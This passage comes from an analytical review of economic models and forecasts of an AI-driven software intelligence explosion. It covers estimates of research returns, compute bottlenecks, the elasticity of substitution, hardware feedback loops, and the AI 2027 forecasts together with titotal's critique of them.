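All these estimates come from a period when compute was growing quickly. If researchers could make some of their improvements only because they had more compute, attributing those improvements to effort would make r too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips, as Chan and colleagues point out. They give scale-dependent methods such as the transformer as a likely example. The error could easily be large enough to bring r below 1. If half of the measured progress depended on growing compute, central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to 0.6 to 0.95.

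Even if the historical estimate is right, it does not directly apply to research done with a fixed amount of compute. If experiments need compute as well as labour, and one can partly replace the other, only labour's share of the returns feeds back into the loop. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which would bring all their estimates below 1.

Counting authors or papers to measure research effort can bias r in either direction. A narrow definition of the field leaves out people whose ideas the field uses, and a broad one includes people who contribute nothing to it. The error in r depends on whether the people wrongly left out or included grew in number faster or slower than the rest. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, their OpenAI measure overstates the growth in effort and makes r too low.

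Most estimates also leave out post-training, which makes them too low. Eth and Davidson guess that including it, along with methods that help models produce output faster, might raise r by up to a factor of 2. They guess that gains in capability might add another factor of 2, which brings their best guess for r to between 1 and 4. When they allow for a fixed stock of chips, that estimate falls to between 0.5 and 2, a range with a geometric mean of 1.

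### Efficiency and capability

The formula for r takes the growth of A as given, but researchers disagree about what A should measure. The feedback loop depends on how much A adds to the automated workforce. Ho and Whitfill allow for this by assuming that effort is proportional to A^c, where c is a constant. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(cλ−β), so progress accelerates if c × r is above 1. An r of 0.8 would be enough if c were 1.5, but an r of 1.4 would not be enough if c were 0.5.

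If A measures inference efficiency, the amount of AI work a chip can do when running a trained model, c is exactly 1. But the available estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, for which c is unknown. Inference efficiency may also have grown faster than training efficiency. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of ability, though cheaper hardware explains part of this.

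In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate c in two ways. If developers use better training methods only to make models cheaper to run, a 4x gain in training efficiency makes them 2x to 4x cheaper, so c is between 0.5 and 1. If developers use the gain to train a more capable model, c may be higher. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on 2. With c anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5, an estimate of r = 1.4 from computer vision could correspond to 0.7 to 3.5 in the units relevant to the feedback loop.

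The higher estimates of r assume that a more capable researcher is worth some number of less capable ones. This is hard to defend at the extremes, since infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would do little for AI research. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, treating capability gains as a larger workforce probably underestimates those gains. But if A should measure intelligence itself, A may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would make r lower.

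Karthik Tadepalli avoids converting one kind of gain into the other by estimating separate returns for each in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Both have to be above 1 for an explosion:

| | Increase per doubling of cumulative effort | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | Doublings of the research each chip can do on automated tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
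| Capability returns | Doublings of the most research possible with unlimited AI labour, given the tasks only humans can do | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

For capability, Tadepalli combined the growth of METR's time horizon with data on how long tasks take people. This gives how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do is shrinking, if the longest tasks follow an assumed distribution.

An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulated draws. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws, so efficiency is usually the limit. No explosions occur in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of draws in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress, which researchers can't measure well, would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning all the other inputs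 would remove 24%.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

An estimate of r does not reveal how far an explosion would go. In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden simulated this. They start when a company has AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's compute stays fixed from then on. Each step of the simulation doubles the quality of the software and then updates two numbers:

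next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = current r − r₀/N.

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour doubles, N is the number of doublings before software reaches its limit, and r₀ is the starting value of r. Because r falls steadily to zero at the limit, even an explosion eventually slows. If r starts at 1.2, progress stops accelerating a sixth of the way to the limit.

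The simulation draws four inputs at random:

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x to 32x | 8x |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limit | 6 to 16 OOMs | 11 OOMs |
| p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

All distances in the range are equally likely. The other three distributions are log-uniform, which gives equal probability to equal ratios, so an initial speed-up between 2x and 4x is as likely as one between 16x and 32x. Given the limits of the range for r, the log-uniform distribution implies a 58% chance that r starts above 1.

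The evidence behind these ranges varies in quality. For the initial speed-up, five AI researchers gave survey answers that implied 10x when they were asked about the total and 28x when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. Two other methods gave 15x and 21x. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

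To estimate the distance to the limit, they compared AI training with human learning. They put a person's lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumed that the first fully automated researchers would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, so matching human efficiency would be a gain of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), give or take 2. They then added 4 to 10 OOMs for ways of learning better than the brain does. This range is mostly guesswork; better learning material, for example, could be worth anywhere from 3x to 300x. The high guesses added up to 14 OOMs, but they lowered the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might have been counted twice.

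For r, they started with the 2024 estimate for computer vision and adjusted it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware for which to invent new methods | 1.7 |
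| Returns fall as software improves before 2030 | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the first only because large adjustments cancel out. The final median is 1.0 if capability gains count for 1.7 instead of 2 in the first adjustment, and 1.5 if they count for 2.5.

The adjustment for experiments matters just as much. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter, arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, so researchers had not been able to run more of them as compute grew. Elsewhere they assume that labour and compute each account for half of research output. If both had grown equally fast in the past, r would need to be cut by half, and the final median would be 0.8.

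The simulation gives these probabilities of compressing several years of overall AI progress into a short period:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one year, and 20 times as fast to produce ten. An initial speed-up drawn from their range has a 60% chance of being at least 6x and a 17% chance of being at least 20x. The one-year probabilities would therefore be almost the same without a feedback loop or a limit on software, because runs that speed up and runs that slow down roughly cancel out. The feedback loop makes more difference over four months, where the initial speed-up alone would give a 21% chance of three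 years of progress and a 0% chance of ten.

When Davidson and Houlden allowed time to retrain each new model, their results changed by no more than two percentage points. Starting from present-day AI and letting automation grow gradually raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, but this version also used a median r of 1.7 and added three orders of magnitude of headroom.

One reader objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. They asked why better data should improve learning by at most 300x and not by 3 million, and worried that a long report with equations and a Monte Carlo simulation would make guesses look like evidence. Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that most of the report's length comes from examining each input from several angles. He argued that writing the assumptions down precisely lets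 other people see what follows from them and substitute their own. He agreed that the distance to the limit was especially uncertain and that a wider range would be fair. Davidson and Houlden also warn of "garbage in, garbage out" and call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

This defends the use of a simulation well, but the reader is right that the probabilities restate Davidson and Houlden's judgements about the inputs. The one-year results mainly restate their judgement about the initial speed-up.

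### How long a tenfold acceleration would take

Chan and colleagues use a simpler calculation with no initial jump, no limit on software and a constant r. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates over the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings (log₂(10)/0.39).

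They round this up to nine doublings and assume that the first takes 4.5 months, which corresponds to efficiency growing about 6x a year. The total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The table repeats the calculation for other values of r, with β still at 1.01. Only the row for 1.39 is Chan and colleagues' own result.

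| r | Gain in efficiency needed | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.1 OOMs | 9 months |
| 1.39 | 2.6 OOMs | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 4.9 OOMs | 31 months |
| 1.1 | 9.9 OOMs | 60 months |
| 0.9 | – | never |

If r, the returns to research effort, is 0.9, each doubling of software performance takes about 7% longer than the one before. If r is 1.1, a tenfold acceleration is possible in theory, but software would have to improve by almost 10 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden think software could reach its limit after as few as 6, and they expect r to fall as it approaches that limit. An r slightly above 1 might therefore never produce a tenfold acceleration.

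The times also depend on which values of λ and β produce a given r. At r = 1.1, keeping λ at 1.40 and changing β instead shortens the wait from 60 months to 48. More importantly, 1.40 may be too high for λ. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. With that value and the same r of 1.39, the tenfold acceleration takes 37 months instead of 17, and the historical averages do not rule out the longer time.

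Even with a realistic λ, the equation puts no limit on how much a larger workforce can achieve at once, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell in which the current level of software limits how much extra research can add at any moment. This model is more realistic, but it has another parameter to estimate from the same limited data.

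### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the historical record. Compute, research staff and data grew together, so better statistics can do little to separate their effects. In an experiment, researchers could change one input while holding the others fixed.

One of Ho and Whitfill's proposals is to measure how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with controlled combinations of algorithms and data, which past papers lack. If most of the progress came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely but still possible, because AI can also generate and filter training data.

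They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Since the budgets would not depend on the researchers' skill, the comparison would show how much compute itself contributes. Randomly varying the number of people or AI agents working on a problem could help separate λ from β.

A third kind of experiment would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, automated researchers could make progress with small experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would limit them less. The most informative test requires a training run at the frontier, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies also hold the records that would improve the historical estimates. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running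 AI researchers.

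## 2025–2026: whether limited compute stops the feedback loop

AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new method works, and training takes compute. A company with a million automated researchers and a fixed stock of chips could have far more ideas than it could test. The researchers could design better experiments, but only up to a point. After that, progress would slow, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

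Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses this objection to argue that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely. Epoch AI's researchers had earlier given an explosion about even odds if research effort is the only input, but they think it probably isn't the only one. Of the kinds of software they have studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, both at about 3x to 4x a year. They admit that these matching rates don't show how much progress researchers could make without the extra compute.

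### What the elasticity of substitution decides

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labour can replace compute. Economists often use a production function in which this elasticity is constant:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. F, the research effort that K and L produce together, replaces E in the feedback equation, so efficiency grows at the rate A^(−β) F^λ.

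Let s be the percentage by which F rises when labour rises by 1%. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to labour. That changes the growth rate by λs − β percent, so progress accelerates only while

r × s > 1.

The value of σ determines what happens to s as labour grows and compute doesn't:

| σ | s as labour grows | Condition for lasting acceleration |
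|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Rises towards 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Stays at 1 − γ | r above 1/(1 − γ) |
| Below 1 | Falls towards 0 | β below 0 |

Anyone who compares r with 1 is therefore assuming that σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, an explosion would require r to be above 3, given Ho and Whitfill's γ of about two-thirds. If σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI improved, in which case a constant number of human researchers could produce one without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu, who derive the same three conditions, find this fairly implausible.

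When σ is below 1, research effort also has a ceiling. If K and L both start at 1, unlimited labour multiplies F by at most γ^(−σ/(1−σ)). Epoch AI has no estimate of σ from AI research, so it uses 0.7, which the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated for labour and capital in US manufacturing. It concludes that the loop would die out before efficiency improved tenfold.

The next table uses γ = 1/2. Most of the maximum speeds come from Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). The last two columns follow from the condition r × s > 1.

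| σ | Maximum speed-up from unlimited labour | Growth in labour before acceleration stops, r = 2.5 | The same, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2x | 1.5x | 3x |
| 0.67 | 4x | 2.3x | 9x |
| 0.70 | 5x | 2.6x | 13x |
| 0.83 | 32x | 7.6x | 243x |
| 0.91 | 1,024x | 58x | 59,000x |
| 1 | No limit | Never stops | Never stops |

Epoch AI's conclusion holds at σ = 0.7 unless r is above about 3.7. Because s starts at one half here, progress never accelerates unless r is above 2, which is higher than all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. The ceilings also depend heavily on γ. With a γ of two-thirds, the 32x ceiling falls to 7.6x.

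### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

In August 2025, Whitfill and Wu published the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They assumed that a company picks the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. If H is the number of staff, w the average wage and p the price of compute, the cheapest mix satisfies

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + σ ln(γ/(1−γ)).

This makes σ the slope of a line. When compute gets 1% cheaper relative to staff, the company uses about σ percent more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu counted only human staff as research labour because they assumed AI had contributed none before 2025.

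Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Those dates give 25 company-years, but the main regressions report 27. Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other staff. Total spending on staff came from company accounts for DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu estimated the remaining wages from job adverts, salary websites and news reports, assuming that salary was 40% of total pay. They based the price of compute on rental rates from each company's cloud provider and guessed which chips the company was using.

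The data were weakest for research compute. *The Information* had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for every company in every year.

Their baseline model treats a unit of compute as equally useful however large the newest AI models are. But researchers may learn little from experiments far below the frontier, in which case a company needs more compute every year just to run the same number of useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second model therefore replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments, xK/T. T is the company's training compute, and x allows for extrapolation. If an experiment a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. The estimating equation becomes

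ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T.

The baseline model gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour easily replaces compute. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. The second model gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after the same allowance. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Even with the larger errors, the 95% intervals are about 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, so each result seems conclusive, but they contradict each other.

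### Why the same data support both answers

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, compute per employee rises 400-fold, and training runs grow 1,000-fold. In the baseline model, companies responded to a tenfold fall in the price of compute by using 400 times as much of it per employee, so σ is log 400 / log 10, or about 2.6.

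In the second model, a near-frontier experiment needs 1,000 times as much compute as before, at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much. Experiments per employee have fallen only to 0.4 of their old level, which gives σ = log 2.5 / log 100, or about 0.2. Companies kept paying for experiments despite the higher cost, as they would if staff could not replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each model. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed greatly. This test is weaker than it looks, because research compute in these data is training compute divided by three, so the same number appears on both sides of the equation. Errors in that number would pull down the estimate of σ in the second model even if the baseline were right.

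The fixed ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, even though the second model is supposed to measure the effect of changing it. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed much. The ratio differs between companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

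Whitfill and Wu also varied the sample and the method. In this table the numbers in brackets are standard errors that allow for errors in the data, except in the last row:

| Version | Company-years | Baseline σ | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
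| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

When different compute prices are used, the baseline estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, from above 1 to below it, although the paper describes the results as qualitatively similar. Using only data since 2020, the baseline estimate is less than one standard error above 1. The evidence that labour can easily replace compute therefore depends on how Whitfill and Wu measured prices and on data from before 2020. The second model's estimates vary less, but they all rely on the same assumed ratio.

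More observations of this kind would not help much. There are only four companies, and over the decade compute got cheaper while training runs and staff grew, so the regressions mostly compare a few trends. Even if σ were 0.89, unlimited labour could still speed up research by a factor of about 300 with γ at one half.

### Replies to the objection

Davidson doubts that an estimate from factories applies to AI research. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise in days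 or weeks.

He next replies that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms let them run each experiment with less compute. If a gain in A increases effective experimental compute by the same proportion as the workforce, both inputs to F grow in proportion to A. Doubling both inputs doubles F, so s is in effect 1 and the condition is again r > 1, whatever the value of σ.

Better algorithms can make up for limited compute only if useful experiments don't have to grow along with the frontier. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make training runs and experiments more efficient by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run stays the same. A company could get around this limit by freezing the capability of its models for a while and using each gain in efficiency to run more experiments at that level.

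Davidson also doubts that near-frontier experiments matter so much. Over the past ten years, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. That is decent evidence against a strict limit, although research staff and total compute also grew and may have made up for the smaller number of experiments.

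Researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments, but this can go wrong if a method's benefit grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. A small experiment would have shown that the transformer was the better design, but researchers extrapolating from it would have badly underestimated the gain. They could also miss a method that only helps at scale.

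Some improvements need few large experiments. Davidson mentions better training data and scaffolding, the software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks. The production function treats research as limited by its weakest part, but he argues that AI companies need only one route that works, so the objection holds only if compute limits every route.

Davidson's main reply is a thought experiment. If trillions of superintelligent researchers joined an AI company today and its compute stayed the same, they could improve every part of the training process, invent better ideas, run smaller experiments and stop failing experiments early. Davidson finds it implausible that this would make progress less than 10 times faster, which implies a σ of at least 0.77. He finds less than 30 times somewhat implausible, which implies a σ of at least 0.83. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers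 gave a median guess of a 6x speedup just from raising every employee from the level of the median one to the level of the best. At σ = 0.7, with γ at one half, even unlimited labour could not produce that speedup.

These guesses are about as hard to check as σ itself, but they show what a sceptic who assumes a low σ must also believe. Davidson notes that labour could in principle replace compute completely, because enough AIs could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. That would be extremely inefficient, so the example shows only that the ceiling cannot hold exactly in the limit.

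A low σ is also hard to reconcile with the historical record. The production function treats compute and staff symmetrically, so at σ = 0.7 extra compute with a fixed staff could never speed up research more than fivefold either. Yet training compute has grown more than a thousandfold since 2020, far more than staff have, and companies still want more of it. A low σ remains plausible if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, which have not multiplied in the same way, but not if it is raw compute.

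Davidson's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would therefore limit an explosion only in its late stages. The formula gives weaker support for that conclusion. With 1,000 times as much labour, research effort rises about 32-fold if σ is 1 but only 10-fold if σ is 0.83. With 100,000 times as much labour, the increases are 316-fold and 20-fold. Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute by at least 5 orders of magnitude in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks.

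### Letting compute grow within the loop

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips, but AI could also help design better chips and earn the money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

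A matrix can combine the loops by listing how much each technology eventually gains when any one of them improves by 1%. The loops cross the threshold when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a set of numbers when it leaves their proportions unchanged, and the dominant one is the largest. With software alone, the matrix has a single entry, r × s, so the condition is r × s > 1, as before.

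An example with both software and hardware research assumes that, for software, σ is 1, γ is one half, and r is 1.2, the lowest central estimate that Ho and Whitfill got from counting papers. For hardware, it uses Davidson's 2023 figure of 5 for r. It also assumes that AI does all the software research and 10% of the hardware research, and that spending on chips stays constant, so compute grows only as fast as chips improve.

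A 1% improvement in software adds 1% to AI labour and 0.5% to software research effort, which eventually yields 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.6%, more software efficiency. A 1% improvement in hardware increases both AI labour and experimental compute, so it yields 1.2% more software efficiency. Either improvement also adds 1% to AI labour in hardware research, where AI does a tenth of the work, so it yields 5 × 0.1, or 0.5%, better hardware.

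| | From 1% better software | From 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in software | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gain in hardware | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The eigenvalues μ solve

(0.6 − μ)(0.5 − μ) − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0,

and the larger one is 1.33. Software alone, at 0.6, would fizzle out, and so would hardware alone, at 0.5. Together they pass the threshold. If software improves by 1.65% and hardware by 1%, for instance, the next gains are 2.19% and 1.33%, each about a third larger than the one before.

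The same calculation shows how much the compute bottleneck matters once compute can grow. In the third column of the next table, each 1% increase in AI labour also raises chip spending by 0.1%. In the last column, σ is below 1 in software research and experiments have become the only limit, so software progress depends entirely on compute.

| Share of hardware research automated | Dominant eigenvalue, σ = 1 | With extra spending on chips | σ below 1, no extra spending |
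|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.06 |

Even a severe compute bottleneck therefore doesn't rule out an explosion if AI also improves the hardware. The example favours hardware progress, though, because it assumes that unlimited AI labour on a tenth of the tasks can keep raising output. If the other tasks are essential, human labour will limit output until AI takes over more of them. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. In their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years.

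In a model like this, the growth rate of compute is no longer something the forecaster enters. Suppose human researchers and other outside inputs add 10 percentage points a year to the growth of both technologies. If a is the automated share of hardware research and σ is 1, the steady growth rates, in percent a year, satisfy

software growth = 10 + 0.6 × software growth + 1.2 × hardware growth

hardware growth = 10 + 5a × (software growth + hardware growth).

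Because spending is constant, compute grows at the same rate as hardware improves. It grows 10% a year if AI does none of the hardware research, 21% if AI does 2% of it and 75% if AI does 4%. At 5%, the eigenvalue reaches 1 and growth never settles at a steady rate, so the equations have no solution. A small error in the automated share can therefore cause a large error in compute growth, which is treated as one of the better-known inputs to the gap formula.

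The eigenvalue determines whether growth accelerates, but not how soon. New software can spread quickly across existing chips, while new chip factories take years to build. *GATE* allows for this kind of delay by making rapid expansion costly. Epoch AI's researchers expect AI to speed up chip production only once companies use it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in much of the economy that supplies that chain.

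Adding loops does not remove the need to know r. With 5% of hardware research automated, raising r for software from 0.96 to 1.9 increases the eigenvalue in the example from 0.87 to 1.37. The strength of the economic loop is also unknown, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimating the threshold with such loops as future work.

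## April–December 2025: the AI 2027 models, their critics and their replacement

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which an AI company automates its coding in March 2027 and builds superintelligence by December. It came with two models, one forecasting when AI will take over coding at a leading company and the other forecasting how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. In December 2025 the group replaced both with a single model that puts the coding milestone about five years later. New data explain only a small part of that change.

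### From time horizons to a superhuman coder

The first model's milestone is the superhuman coder (SC), which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines as an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 copies of the AI for every human research engineer.

The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024. Each of them guessed what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of full-time work. Lifland's was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

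They gave a 40% to 45% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Their argument was that long tasks draw on the same general skills, such as planning, so going from one-month to two-month tasks may be easier than going from one day to two. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

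t = T (1 − (1−α)ⁿ) / α.

The table applies this formula to both requirements, with T at 4.5 months and no help from AI. The times are in months.

| Reduction per doubling | To 1.5 months of work | To 10 years of work | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's required time horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. If growth is exponential, it takes 28 months longer to reach, but if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it takes only 8 months longer. Superexponential growth therefore makes the required horizon, which is the hardest number to guess, much less important, but it makes the forecast depend on α.

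The model then accounts for AI speeding up AI research. It treats the times above as months of progress at the 2024 pace, assumes that half of this progress comes from algorithms, and speeds up that half as AI improves. In Lifland's median case, AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. After small adjustments for cost and unreleased models, Lifland's median date for that arrival was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

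Lifland put more weight on the second method, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. The method takes the date when AI matches the best humans on those tasks and adds the time to cross seven gaps between the benchmark and real work. Lifland's medians included 18 months for longer tasks, 6 for working without clear feedback and 7 for becoming cheap and fast enough. The medians for all seven gaps add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace, and his median date was December 2028. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same method and got 2032, partly because they allowed 18 months for working without clear feedback.

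### Human research time and speed-up multipliers

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked how long human researchers would need for each step towards superintelligence with no AI help and no additional compute. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at the beginning and end of each step.

If a step needs H years of human research and the multiplier rises exponentially from m₀ to m₁ as the work progresses, the step takes

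H (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀).

Applying this to their medians gives:

| Step | Human research needed (80% interval) | Multiplier | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to an AI as good as the best human AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5x to 25x | 5 months |
| From there to an AI vastly better at AI research | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25x to 250x | 4 months |
| From there to superintelligence at every cognitive task | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250x to 2,000x | 2 months |

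Kokotajlo and Lifland also gave a 15% chance that the first step would take no time, because the first superhuman coder might already be a superb researcher. Their simulation gave a median of about 13 months for all three steps, a little more than the sum of the last column. In this forecast, 118 years of human research fit into about a year.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast. They guessed that the first multiplier, the speedup of research as a whole, would be only 5x because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. The 25x figure relied mainly on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical workforces.

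The later steps are fast only if the multipliers more than offset the growing difficulty of the work. The upper end of the interval for the last step is a million years of human research, which would take about 1,700 years even with the same multipliers. The 80% interval for superintelligence therefore ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

### Titotal's objections

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. The central objection was that the superexponential curve reaches an infinite time horizon in a finite time, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. As n grows in the formula above, t approaches T/α, which is 45 months at the model's median values.

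A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The change made current AI 60 billion times less capable by this measure, but the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The median moved to 2035, mainly because many simulated runs used other curves.

The simulation also fixed α at 10% in every superexponential run, so its wide intervals left out uncertainty about one of the most important inputs. Lifland added a distribution for α in May, but titotal argued that this didn't solve the larger problem, the choice of curve.

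To show why, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. One was the superexponential curve, with α at 8.4%, and the other had a rate of doubling that increased steadily. The two fitted almost equally well, but the first predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the second predicted a horizon of a few months. Varying T and α in a simulation cannot show which curve is right.

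Titotal then ran the model backwards to compare it with the past. The model implied that AI assistance made AI research about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up was 3% to 30%. With these speed-ups included, the superexponential curve also fit earlier time horizons poorly.

The write-up of the second method showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the fit had informed those choices. Titotal thought readers would trust the model too much if they believed the data had produced the dates directly.

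### What the forecasters conceded

The forecasters answered at length in December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They found that a coding error had largely caused the model's poor match with the past. The program had interpolated the whole multiplier on a logarithmic scale, which made its value halfway between 1.1 and 8.5 equal to √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.1. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.9. Correcting the error delayed the median by nine months.

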